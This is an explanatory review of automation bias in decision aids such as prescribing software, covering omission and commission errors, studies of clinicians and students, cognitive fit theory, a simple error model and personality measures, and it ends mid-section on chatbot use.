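# Fitting decision aids to their users to reduce automation errors

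## Automation errors and the proposal to fit the aid to its user

A decision aid is a computer system that gives a person advice, warnings or analysis for a decision the person still makes. Pilots use such aids when flying, and doctors use them when prescribing. The aids usually improve decisions, but they also make mistakes. People tend to adopt those mistakes because they rely on the aid's output instead of checking for themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. One proposed remedy is cognitive fit, which means designing the aid to suit how the individual user reasons.

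A family doctor, for example, might use software that checks each new drug against everything the patient already takes and warns of dangerous pairs. Its database is good but incomplete, and it occasionally misses a pair that could cause serious bleeding or warns about a harmless one. The doctor could look up both drugs in a reference work every time, but the appointment is too short for that.

### What counts as an error

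If no warning appears for the dangerous pair and the doctor signs the prescription, the doctor makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. If a warning appears for the harmless pair and the doctor withholds a drug the patient needs, the doctor makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis at City University London, traces the distinction to flight simulations of the 1990s. Students in those simulations often followed a computer's wrong advice even though the experimenters had told them it could err.

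Complacency is a related term for poor monitoring. A doctor whose software has been right for months may stop reading the drug list. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are least likely to catch an aid's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Goddard ties complacency to divided attention, whereas automation bias can also affect someone who has only one task and gives the aid's output too much weight. Both lead to the same omission and commission errors, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting errors.

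Suppose the doctor writes 100 prescriptions and the software gives correct advice on 80 of them (these numbers are invented). The absence of a warning counts as advice because it implies that the pair is safe.

| The two drugs are | The software | Cases | What the doctor gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dangerous together | warns | 20 | overrides 3 warnings |
| dangerous together | shows nothing | 10 | signs 7 prescriptions (omission errors) |
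| harmless together | warns | 10 | withholds 5 drugs (commission errors) |
| harmless together | shows nothing | 60 | withholds 1 drug |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the user follows, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct advice that the user rejects. This doctor followed wrong advice in 12 of 20 cases (60%) and rejected correct advice in 4 of 80 (5%). Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so a researcher needs both rates to judge it. The doctor followed most of the wrong advice, which can't be seen from the overall agreement rate of 88%, even though that rate sounds like healthy trust in a good tool.

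Even the 60% includes errors not caused by automation bias, because a doctor who had never heard of the interaction would have signed some of those seven dangerous prescriptions without the software. Researchers account for such errors by giving the same kind of case to people who have no aid and comparing the error rates, or by asking each person for an answer before and after the advice appears.

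Comparing users' answers before and after advice reveals negative consultations, in which a user changes a right answer to a wrong one. For example, a doctor correctly judges a pair of drugs harmless, then sees a warning and deletes one of them. Goddard regards negative consultations as the clearest measure of automation bias, and found four earlier studies of clinicians in which they occurred in 6% to 11% of cases. In one, by Friedman and colleagues, diagnostic software led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and to drop it in 6%.

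Such percentages depend heavily on the denominator. In Goddard's own experiment with general practitioners, 27 negative consultations were 5.2% of all 520 cases but 17.3% of the 156 cases in which the advice was wrong. The four earlier studies did not report how often their aids were wrong, so their rates are hard to compare with one another or with hers. The method probably also understates the problem, because someone who has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice has already done some of the thinking that people skip when they show automation bias.

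### How large the effect is

In a controlled experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees each prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each case included one drug that the patient plainly should not receive, and all the other drugs listed were safe. A pharmacist rated one of the nine possible errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

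Each student worked through three cases with no alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. Correct alerts warned only about the harmful drug, while in the incorrect cases the system gave no alert for the harmful drug and a false alert for a safe one. Students could open a drug reference from the prescribing screens throughout. The researchers told them that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should always double-check the alerts against the reference.

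An omission error meant failing to detect the harmful drug. A commission error meant leaving out the safe drug that the false alert concerned or, in the other conditions, a comparable safe drug. The rates, over all levels of difficulty, were these:

| | Omission errors | Commission errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

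Students missed about half of the harmful drugs on their own, but only one in twelve when the system warned them. The remaining misses were cases of underreliance, in which a student overrode a correct warning. When the system failed, students did worse than they had without it.

Compared with the no-alert row, false alerts swayed the students in this experiment about twice as much as missing ones, although giving a patient a dangerous drug may well be the more serious mistake. The bottom row shows an error rate of 77.8% for missing alerts and 64.3% for false ones. But the students would have missed 49.1% of the harmful drugs anyway, so missing alerts added only about 29 percentage points. Hardly anyone withheld a safe drug unprompted, so false alerts added about 57 points.

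Lyell and colleagues expected harder cases and interruptions to increase automation errors, but neither did. The hard cases listed eight drugs instead of three, but students without alerts missed about as many harmful drugs in both kinds of case, which suggests that the extra drugs did not make the task much harder. The study was also limited because the patients were imaginary, the students had little practice in prescribing, and the alerts were wrong in half of the cases that had any, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Lyell and colleagues decline to infer an error rate for real clinics.

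Other experiments found smaller effects in the same direction. When Goddard pooled four healthcare studies that had a comparison group, people with a faulty aid made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases, compared with 172 of 407 for people without one. The risk of a wrong decision was 26% higher with the faulty aid (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Three of the studies tested computer readings of electrocardiograms, and the fourth compared computer-generated drug orders with handwritten ones, so the pooled figure covers a narrow set of tasks.

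The problem persists with newer forms of AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias in their diagnoses while using a state-of-the-art language model. Fluent, confident prose could plausibly sway people more than a bare alert does, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

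The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Expertise gave some protection, but the accuracy of very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

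### Which differences between users matter

The radiologists' results show that averages hide differences between people, and the case for fitting an aid to its user starts from such differences. Goddard set out to map everything that might influence automation bias, first in a broad survey of the literature and then in a systematic review that narrowed 13,821 papers to 74 studies. She sorts the possible causes into four groups:

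- **Context:** the culture of the workplace, its organisation and the training it gives.
- **Task:** how difficult the decision is, how much time there is and what is at risk.
- **User:** whatever the person brings to the decision, from age to trust in computers.
- **System:** the aid itself, including where advice appears on the screen and whether it comes with a level of confidence.

User factors include personality and cognitive style (a supposedly stable preference for one way of taking in and processing information), as well as fatigue, clinical experience, self-confidence and familiarity with the software. A designer has to separate these because they call for different responses.

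Some user characteristics are lasting traits. If a family doctor dislikes effortful thinking, a questionnaire could in principle detect this once, and the software could keep the same setting for years. Fatigue is temporary. A doctor who checks every warning at nine in the morning may accept them unchecked at six in the evening, and a questionnaire completed months earlier would not detect that. The software would have to detect the change as it happens, or the clinic would have to shorten the day. Time pressure is similar, though Goddard classifies it as a task factor. Expertise grows, so a setting that suits a trainee will be out of date within a few years.

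Trust does not fall neatly under any of these headings, because it is partly a general attitude to computers and partly something the doctor has learned from this particular software. Studies of "user characteristics" often group such things together, so a finding about experience or tiredness can be mistaken for support for tailoring an aid to someone's personality.

### The proposal and its first evidence

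The phrase "cognitive fit" has two meanings. The original meaning, task fit, comes from a theory associated with the information systems researcher Iris Vessey and refers to a match between how information is presented and what the task requires. For the prescribing software, task fit would concern whether a list or a diagram makes it easier to see which of a patient's nine drugs clash, regardless of the user. Person fit is a match between an aid's design and the individual user's traits or reasoning habits. It concerns whether a doctor who works through details should get a different warning from a colleague who goes by first impressions. Goddard's glossary combines the two, defining cognitive fit as a correspondence between the task, the presentation format and the individual's cognitive style.

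The case for fitting a decision aid to its task does not automatically support fitting it to its user. *Cognitive Fit*, an experiment in the original tradition, even advised designers to focus on task characteristics rather than on satisfying individual managers' desires.

Goddard proposes person fit, the match between a decision aid and its user, as a remedy for automation bias. In summarizing the literature, she lists the best-supported influences, including trust, self-confidence, experience, task difficulty and time pressure, and adds that the fit between aid and user has "strong underlying effects on judgement and decision making behaviour". She later notes that personality and cognitive characteristics may make some people more prone to automation errors, and suggests that aids with good cognitive fit could lower the error rate.

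The evidence behind these statements is thin. The most direct support is the claim that a number of studies have improved performance by tailoring the presentation of information to individual cognitive styles. Both references for that claim are to the same article, Smelcer and Carmel (1997), *The effectiveness of different representations for managerial problem solving*. Their experiment compared maps with tables for solving geographic problems and found that maps generally produced faster answers, with a larger advantage on harder problems. Smelcer and Carmel varied the display, the type of geographic relationship and the difficulty, none of which is a trait of the user. The result is therefore good evidence for task fit but provides no evidence about cognitive style. The experiment also did not test whether people could recognise wrong advice.

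Goddard's other sources are less relevant. One study found that people with an "innovative" cognitive style were more likely to see a new technology as useful and easy to use, but this concerns acceptance of technology, not errors in using it. Another found that learning style correlated with a positive attitude to a diagnostic aid. She also cites Huber for the view that designers should consider cognitive style, though Huber's 1983 article is best known as a critique of that idea.

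The systematic review does not fill the gap. It gives some reason to think that people differ in how readily they over-rely on an aid, but a single design could still be best for everyone. The countermeasures it covers include training, holding users accountable for their decisions, making advice less prominent and showing an up-to-date confidence level beside each piece of advice, but none involves matching the aid to the individual.

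Goddard included fit in the model for her own experiment and predicted that a better fit would bring "greater and more appropriate reliance". She did not test this because she considered fit too complex to measure and manipulate within the thesis. Greater reliance is not always more appropriate. A doctor who relies more on the prescribing software will heed more of its true warnings, but will also heed more of the false ones unless the better fit makes them easier to recognise.

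## How fit could lower errors, and how it could raise them

Cognitive fit theory grew out of a dispute over whether graphs or tables lead to better decisions. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s gave contradictory results, and in 1991 Iris Vessey argued that neither format was better in general because each suited a different kind of task. Her theory describes how a display reduces or adds to its readers' mental work. Catching a decision aid's mistakes also takes mental work, so the theory gives some idea of how a well-designed aid could make that easier. It is less useful for explaining how a design can increase errors by making the aid more convincing.

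### How a match between display and task helps

Suppose the family doctor wants to prescribe a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The software holds two years of the patient's kidney test results and can show them as a table of numbers or as a line on a graph. Christiaens, Wets and Vanthienen (1998), in *Developing a Decision Support System Using the Cognitive Fit Approach*, explain the theory in terms that translate into these steps:

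1. The display makes some information easy to pick out. A graph emphasises the relations between values, which people mostly take in by eye. A table emphasises individual values, which people read and compare one at a time.
2. The task calls for a particular kind of information. To judge whether the patient's kidneys are getting worse, the doctor needs a trend. To judge whether the latest result is above the drug's safety limit, the doctor needs one exact number.
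3. The display and the task together shape the doctor's mental representation, meaning the picture of the problem that the doctor reasons from.
4. If the display and the task emphasise the same kind of information, the doctor can read the display and solve the problem with the same mental process. If they don't, the doctor first has to convert the information, for example by assembling a trend from a column of numbers or by estimating a number from the height of a line.

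When there is a match, "there will be no need to transform the mental representation", Vessey writes in a passage quoted in *Cognitive fit theory*, an entry in TheorizeIt's online guide to information systems theories.

People can still reach the right answer despite a mismatch, but it takes more effort. The theory assumes that people choose the strategy that minimises effort and error combined. A doctor with time to spare may convert the numbers carefully and lose only a minute, but a doctor in a hurry may glance at the last two results and guess the trend, which is less accurate.

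Christiaens and colleagues tried to use the theory to design an aid for quality control at a chemical company. They interviewed the managers of three laboratories and identified about 15 types of decision. Under the theory, staff deciding whether to accept a delivery of raw material should get a table, because they compare individual values, while staff deciding which suppliers have performed best should get a graph, because they compare patterns over time. Even simple decisions were hard to classify as suited to a table or a graph, and the more complex ones combined several tasks, so the theory did not identify a single best format for them. Designers can therefore struggle to fit an aid to its task even before they consider who will use it.

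Christiaens and colleagues cite two findings from research on decision-making that apply directly to automation errors. People tend to use only the information that a display shows explicitly, and they often ignore anything they would have to convert. They also adapt their thinking to the display, even when they are free to think about the problem differently. If software warns about a drug but shows the evidence against the warning in a form that the doctor would have to convert, the doctor will probably not use that evidence.

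Vessey and Dennis Galletta tested the theory on 128 business students in the experiment reported in *Cognitive Fit*. A matching display markedly improved performance on tasks that required exact values. The display also influenced the students' mental representations more than their understanding of the task did. Many students had some insight into which display suited which task, but they generally preferred tables to graphs, so their preferences would have been an unreliable guide for a designer.

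A later study, *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* (Dennis and Carte, 1998), compared maps with tables. People worked faster with maps, but they were more accurate only when the task depended on which areas bordered each other. On other tasks, maps made them less accurate. *Does Fit Matter?* studied teams that performed a task repeatedly. The fit between technology and task predicted performance soon after the teams adopted the technology but not later, because the teams adapted their ways of working. An advantage measured in a one-hour experiment may therefore fade with practice.

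These experiments studied how well people work with information and tools, but did not test whether a matching display helps people reject wrong advice. The theory gives reason to expect it would, if the display is suited to checking the advice. Checking calls for a graph that makes the patient's declining kidney function easy to see, rather than one that makes the software's recommendation easy to grasp.

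### Why fitting the person is a further claim

Cognitive fit theory makes the same prediction for everyone who reads the display. A graph should help with trends whether the doctor is methodical or intuitive. To justify giving the two kinds of doctor different displays, a designer needs evidence of a crossover interaction, in which each kind of user does better with a different design. If graphs help methodical doctors a lot and intuitive doctors a little, both should still get the graph.

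Vessey and Galletta did examine one difference between people, testing whether students performed even better when their problem-solving skills matched the display and the task. They did, but *Cognitive Fit* describes the extra benefit as small compared with that of matching the display to the task. Unlike lasting traits, skills are also something people can learn, so training might achieve the same benefit without a second version of the display.

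*The effect of task–individual–technology fit on user attitude and performance* (Parkes, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment with 94 people that separated the kinds of fit more fully. Each participant played an administrator in charge of a company in financial trouble, and had to recommend either letting it continue to trade or closing it and selling its assets. Parkes built a decision aid for the experiment and examined the fit between the aid and the task, the aid and the user, and the task and the user.

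Parkes measured two kinds of performance. Technology performance was how well people used the aid to get a good recommendation, and task performance was how well they then made the decision. Someone who gets a sound recommendation but ignores it can do well on the first and badly on the second.

A match between the aid and the user changed people's attitude to the aid, but performance depended on how well the aid suited the task and how well the task suited the user. People whose aid suited them could also overestimate how much it improved their decisions. Parkes concludes that designers who want better performance, rather than a better attitude, should fit the aid to the task.

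This result is a limited warning about person fit. If an aid that suits its users seems more useful than it is, they have less reason to check it. But Parkes matched the aid to the user's level of expertise, so the result does not show what would happen if the aid matched personality or cognitive style. The study also did not measure reliance on wrong advice, which would have been hard to define because the recommendation was a judgement with no single correct answer.

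### A simple model of the errors

Whether fit reduces errors depends on what it does to checking, and a small model makes the dependence explicit. For each decision, let

- *e* be the probability that the aid's advice is wrong,
- *v* the probability that the user checks the advice,
- *c* the probability that a check reveals the mistake when the advice is wrong, and
- *o* the probability that the user overrides advice that is right.

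Wrong advice causes an error unless the user checks it and the check succeeds, which happens with probability *vc*. Right advice causes an error only if the user overrides it. The total probability of an error is therefore

*e*(1 − *vc*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The overreliance rate is therefore 1 − *vc*, and the underreliance rate is *o*.

The model rests on several assumptions:

- Advice and decisions are either right or wrong, and all errors count equally.
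- The user follows all wrong advice that a check does not catch.
- A user who catches a mistake goes on to make the right decision.
- The user checks wrong advice as often as right advice, so nothing about a mistake looks suspicious in advance.
- Checking right advice does not itself lead the user to override it.

Over 1,000 decisions, a hypothetical aid that is wrong 10% of the time gives wrong advice in 100 cases and right advice in 900. At the baseline, the user checks half of the advice and catches 60% of the mistakes in that half. The user catches 30 of the 100 mistakes and follows the other 70. The user also overrides 2% of the right advice, which adds 18 errors, for a total of 88.

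Now suppose a designer changes the aid to fit the user better. The table compares a change that makes checking easier with one that makes the advice more convincing. All the probabilities are invented.

| | *v* | *c* | *o* | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden | Total errors | Advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 70 | 18 | 88 | 95.2% |
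| Checking is easier | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 44 | 18 | 62 | 92.6% |
| Advice is more convincing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 82 | 9 | 91 | 97.3% |

Easier checking removes 26 errors. More convincing advice prevents nine needless overrides but leads the user to follow wrong advice 12 more times, so total errors rise by three. A researcher who judged success only by how often users accepted the advice would reverse the correct ranking of the three designs.

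With these figures, the convincing design produces as many errors as the baseline when the aid is wrong about 7.7% of the time, and fewer when the aid is wrong less often. For an aid that is wrong 5% of the time, the baseline gives 54 errors and the convincing design about 51, because there is more right advice to accept and less wrong advice to catch. Easier checking gives the fewest, 41. This comparison assumes that the user's checking stays constant, but people tend to check less as an aid becomes more reliable. It also treats a needless override as equal to a missed danger. If following a wrong all-clear could kill a patient, a designer should not accept more such errors in return for fewer unnecessary changes of drug.

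Real aids also violate the model's assumption that each probability can change independently. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe ways an aid can make people miss problems without making them complacent. When software is made more sensitive, it misses fewer dangers but usually produces more false alarms. The user spends time dismissing these and has less time to search, so improving one part of *e* lowers *v*.

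An aid can also change how much evidence its users need before they act. A radiologist working alone might recall a patient because of a moderately suspicious mark on a mammogram, but with software that highlights suspicious areas, might do so only if the software highlights the mark too. In a study of such software, Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some mammogram readers' errors on some cases and increased other errors, even among readers who said they distrusted it. Designers therefore cannot assume that sceptical users are unaffected by an aid.

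### What determines whether people check

The model holds *v* fixed, but users have reasons for checking or not checking. Their choice can be modelled with the same trade-off between effort and error that Vessey's theory assumes. Let *p* be the user's own estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* the loss from following a mistake and *k* the effort a check takes. Checking is worthwhile when *pcL* is greater than *k*.

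Suppose a doctor thinks a warning has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 60% of wrong warnings, and following a wrong warning would add an hour of work later. By these estimates, a check saves an average of 3.6 minutes of later work, so the doctor should make one that takes two minutes. If a more persuasive presentation lowers the doctor's estimate of the chance of error to 3%, the check saves only about a minute and the doctor should skip it, although the software is no more accurate than before. If a better layout cuts the check to 30 seconds, it is worthwhile even at the lower estimate. Few doctors do this calculation, but a more persuasive presentation still makes them less likely to check, and a quicker check makes them more likely to.

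Researchers call the difficulty of a check verification complexity. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, explain it as the number of steps a person needs to check the aid's output, where a step consists of acquiring, transforming, interpreting or using information. To check a warning about two drugs, the doctor might have to open a reference work, convert a brand name into the name the reference uses, judge whether the interaction matters for this patient and apply the answer to the prescription. Converting the name is a transforming step, the same kind of conversion that a poor match between display and task creates. A display that suits the checking task could remove this step, raising *v* because the check would take less effort and *c* because the doctor would have fewer chances to make a mistake.

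The idea of verification complexity comes from *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review that narrowed 890 papers to 40, six of them in health care. Many human factors researchers believed that automation bias occurred only when people were doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing one task, typically when the task was a diagnosis and the aid's output was hard to verify. This pattern comes from comparing studies that varied in many other ways, and few of them reported whether errors with the aid differed significantly from errors without it. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing users' mental load as a remedy.

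More direct evidence comes from a second analysis of the medical students who prescribed for fictional patients. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the system's logs to see when the 120 students opened the built-in drug reference, leaving out the cases with interruptions. Students looked up the harmful drug in 47% of cases without alerts, but in only 15% of cases where the alert system was on and failed to warn about that drug.

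When a false alert flagged a safe drug, students looked the drug up in 49% of cases, about three times the rate for a harmful drug with no alert. Without an alert, the user has no warning to prompt a check. Putting the evidence beside each alert might reduce commission errors, but it would not reduce omission errors, because in those cases no alert appears.

Among students who looked up the relevant drug in the reference, 46% still made the omission error and 46% the commission error, even though the reference contained the information they needed. This puts *c* in the model at only about 0.54. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera link this to earlier findings on "looking but not seeing", in which people have the right information in front of them but do not process it. Students who avoided errors also spent a larger share of their time on the references, so counting how many people open a reference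 overstates how many really check.

The same figures allow a rough test of the model. If students had followed all the wrong advice that the reference did not help them catch, they would have made errors in about 92% of cases with a missing alert and 74% of cases with a false one. The actual rates were 77% and 65%. Some students rejected the wrong advice without opening the reference, presumably because they already knew about the drug. The model can still hold if "checking" includes recalling what one has learned, but then no log can measure *v* completely.

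Students also differed in how much they checked. Of the 120, 34 opened at least one reference in every case and 11 never opened any. When students did open references, differences between individuals accounted for 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent reading them. Designers could therefore try to fit the aid to how much each user checks. These differences could reflect personality, knowledge or how seriously each student took the experiment, and the logs don't show which.

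The time and effort that checking takes only partly explain why people fail to check. In the experiment, the reference was easy to reach, the researchers had told the students to trust it over the alerts, and there was no time limit. A separate analysis of the experiment found that students who made omission errors had a lower mental load than those who did not, which suggests that they were putting in less effort rather than being overwhelmed. Christiaens and colleagues also cite a 1991 study by Todd and Benbasat, which concluded that people use decision support to save time, not to become more accurate. If that is right, a doctor whose software makes checking quicker may use the time saved to finish sooner, leaving *v* unchanged.

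According to Lyell and colleagues, attempts to encourage checking have had little success. Hondrich and Ruschemeier offer one possible reason. Checking requires an aid whose output people can verify, a user able to verify it and a setting that leaves room to do so, and improving one of these does not make up for a weakness in another. Few studies have measured the burden on clinicians. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, still describe the demands of supervising AI systems as understudied and single out the burden of verification.

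### How fit could make wrong advice more persuasive

In 1998, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, who study accounting information systems, published the theory of technology dominance, which links fit directly to reliance. The theory concerns when people rely on an intelligent decision aid and when the aid comes to control the decision in practice. Arnold and Sutton use "cognitive fit" to mean a match between how the aid works through a problem and how an experienced decision maker would. This is closer to person fit than Vessey's meaning is, although it concerns how practitioners in a field usually reason more than one individual's traits.

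TheorizeIt lists the theory's eight propositions, and the first four concern reliance on the aid. Among people with low to moderate experience, those with less experience rely on it more. People also rely on it more when the task is more complex. Familiarity with the aid and cognitive fit each increase reliance, but the theory predicts this only when the user is experienced and finds the task complex.

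According to the theory, novices rely on an aid whether or not its reasoning is familiar, because they have little else to go on. Experienced doctors can use their own knowledge, so they need a reason to rely on the aid instead, and cognitive fit can provide one. Fit therefore affects the people best equipped to catch the aid's mistakes. Greater reliance could improve their decisions if they use their knowledge to judge the aid's advice. But if familiar reasoning makes them stop checking, they may miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

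The remaining propositions concern dominance. The theory predicts a greater risk of poor decisions when an aid has far more expertise than its user, because a novice cannot judge whether the aid's output makes sense or whether the aid suits the problem. A trainee doctor who enters the wrong diagnosis may receive plausible advice for a disease the patient does not have. The theory also predicts that people who use such an aid for years will lose skills. In the model, *c* would then fall over time, and a design that reduced errors in its first month could increase them later.

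Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2023), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, develop the account of how these short-term and long-term effects arise. They argue that advances in the design of such systems have worsened some of the weaknesses and reduced some of the benefits. The paper is theoretical, so it refines the predictions without testing them.

A field study by Williams (2020), *The Role of Complexity within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance*, shows how hard it is to infer errors from reliance. Williams analysed more than 4,900 transactions from an organisation that used an intelligent decision aid in its ordinary business. People relied less on the aid when its hidden decision-making component was more complex, and this complexity also altered the relationship between experience and reliance. Williams regards the results as supporting and extending the theory.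 However, he did not separately measure how often people relied on wrong advice, so the results do not show whether users who rejected the aid's recommendation avoided a mistake or made one.

The experiment closest to person fit concerns lie detection. *User acceptance of knowledge-based system recommendations* (Giboney, Brown and colleagues, 2015) examines a system that judged whether someone was being deceptive and explained its judgement, and how well those explanations matched users' own. Someone who thinks that liars' voices give them away, for example, would find an explanation based on vocal pitch a better fit than one based on eye movements.

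Giboney and colleagues compared two theories that make opposite predictions about how long people spend on an explanation that fits them. Cognitive fit theory predicts that a fitting explanation will have more influence and take less time to evaluate, because the user has less to convert. Research on person–environment fit, which examines how people respond to surroundings that suit them, predicts that people will spend longer on a fitting explanation. In the experiment, fitting explanations influenced people more, as cognitive fit theory predicts, but people took longer to evaluate them, as person–environment fit research predicts.

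If people used the extra time to test the explanation against the evidence, *v* went up. But they may have used it to elaborate an argument they already favored, which would have made them more confident without making them more accurate. In the clinical study *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations led users to reflect for longer when they disagreed with the model. That may work like cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they accept advice. Time spent on an explanation that users already agree with is weaker evidence of scrutiny.

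Greater influence could likewise lower errors or raise them. People judge correctly whether someone is lying only about half the time, so a reasonably accurate system could improve their decisions just by persuading them more often. Giboney and colleagues wanted to overcome resistance to such systems, so acceptance was a sensible outcome to measure, but they do not report a separate measure of reliance on wrong recommendations. Their result therefore supports the claim that fit makes an aid more persuasive, but it does not show whether fit raised or lowered appropriate reliance.

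An experiment that did separate right from wrong advice suggests that explanations can help and harm at the same time. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people classify prices online with advice from an AI system. Some saw which features had contributed to each piece of advice, and the others saw only the advice. The researchers counted positive consultations, in which right advice corrects a wrong answer, separately from negative ones.

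Explanations made the system seem more transparent. Transparency was directly associated with fewer negative consultations, as one would expect if people could see where the system had gone wrong. But it was also associated with more trust in the system's competence and with holding the system responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more negative consultations. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on positive consultations, so the additional trust came with more harm from wrong advice and no matching benefit from right advice.

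The researchers varied only the explanations and did not independently vary trust or the sense of responsibility. The experiment is therefore better evidence that both routes exist than that trust itself caused the additional errors. It also did not test person fit, because the researchers did not match the explanations to individual participants.

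## Personality, trust and the enjoyment of thinking

In the price-classification experiment by Matschak and colleagues, people who trusted the AI system more also changed more correct answers to wrong ones. Some of that trust may be a lasting disposition. People also differ in how much they enjoy thinking and in broader personality traits. If one of these dispositions reliably led to automation errors, a designer could give the users most at risk a different aid.

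Studies of these links measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- **Stated trust** is what people say about an aid. A family doctor might call the prescribing software dependable.
- **Use** is the choice to consult an aid, or to hand it a decision, when one could manage without it.
- **Overreliance** is following the aid's advice when it is wrong.

A disposition can predict one of these but not another. For example, a doctor who says computers are unreliable may still sign a dangerous prescription because no warning appeared and the next patient is waiting.

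### What the questionnaires measure

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking people to rate, on a five-point scale, how well six statements described them. The statements included "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and, scored in reverse, "Thinking is not my idea of fun". Checking an aid's advice feels like more effort to someone with a low score, so fewer checks seem worthwhile. The trait concerns motivation, and a person can enjoy hard problems without being good at them.

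Cognitive reflection is the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. Researchers measure it with a short test instead of a questionnaire. In one item, quoted by Gizmodo, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and test-takers must say how long 100 machines would need to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. People who tend to accept the tempting answer should find it especially hard to reject an aid that gives the same answer.

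General trust in machines, or propensity to trust, is how much a person trusts machines before getting to know a particular system. In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, a doctoral dissertation on medical screening, Hass (2019) measured it with a six-item scale that includes "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". Hass measured trust in the specific system separately, with items such as "I can depend on the automation". A doctor with high general trust starts out thinking that a warning is unlikely to be wrong, and so has less reason to check it.

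Complacency potential is a readiness to stop monitoring automation that usually works. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a scale for it in 1993. People answer questions about familiar situations, such as whether they would trust computer-aided surgery to remove a tumour and whether automation has made flying safer. The subscales cover confidence, reliance, trust and safety. The scale measures only indirectly how carefully people monitor automation, because someone could agree that autopilots make flying safer and still watch one closely.

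Drzakowski (2005) later re-analysed the scale's structure and revised its items in a master's thesis, *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*. In 2019, Merritt and colleagues published a new version with more direct questions about behaviour, including whether people would hand tasks to automation when busy and how closely they would watch it.

The Big Five are the broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Hass measured them with the 44-item Big Five Inventory, in which people rate how well descriptions such as "does a thorough job" (an item for conscientiousness) fit them. A conscientious doctor might check more warnings, and an agreeable one might be slower to contradict advice. Neuroticism is a tendency to worry, which might lead a doctor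 either to doubt the software or to rely on it.

Attitude to AI is a general belief that AI is useful and good. Yu and colleagues measured it with four items, including "I believe that AI will improve my life", which people rated from 1 to 10. The attitude overlaps with trust, but someone can expect AI to improve medicine and still distrust the software in a particular clinic. In Yu and colleagues' samples, attitude to AI was almost unrelated to need for cognition, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.19.

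### Stated trust and use

The Big Five personality traits have some connection with how much people say they trust machines. In *Trusting the Machine*, a survey of 114 students, those higher in conscientiousness or neuroticism reported a lower propensity to trust AI. The survey did not involve watching anyone use an AI system.

In Hass's main study, user characteristics predicted how much trust students expressed in an automated aid, but did not significantly predict how often they actually used it. The 244 students looked at 100 photographs of skin and had to say whether each showed cancer. For each photograph, they could either judge it themselves or hand the decision to the aid. Hass set the aid to be right 60% of the time, about as often as untrained people were on the same photographs, so that neither choice was plainly better.

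One possible reason is that the students saw the correct answer after every photograph. By the middle of the task they knew a good deal about this aid, and that knowledge may have mattered more than any general disposition. The study also couldn't measure overreliance, because once students handed over a decision, they couldn't reject the aid's answer.

Drzakowski reached a similar result with 253 students who searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could use an automatic screener. Trust in the screener and liking for it affected both how students used it and how they monitored it. Conscientiousness, extraversion and a wish to reduce mental effort had no significant effect on either. Because Drzakowski set out to vary trust in this screener experimentally, the effects of trust and liking concern attitudes to one machine and do not show that a lasting trait matters.

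Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are broader but do not address overreliance. Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality*, examined how personality relates to accepting robots. The relationship varied greatly with the trait, the task, the region of the world, and the age and gender mix of the sample. *How Big Five Personality Traits affect Information and Communication Technology Use* combined 48 studies and found that the traits were largely associated with using various technologies. Neither result shows who will follow wrong advice, because someone who readily adopts a new technology may also be good at noticing its mistakes.

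Yu and colleagues studied use more directly. In their first study, published in May 2026, 498 American adults each completed four tasks and could consult a chatbot on any of them. Some tasks were trivial, such as adding 27 and 56, and none took more than five minutes. People used the chatbot on 47% of tasks, although a separate group had predicted 33%.

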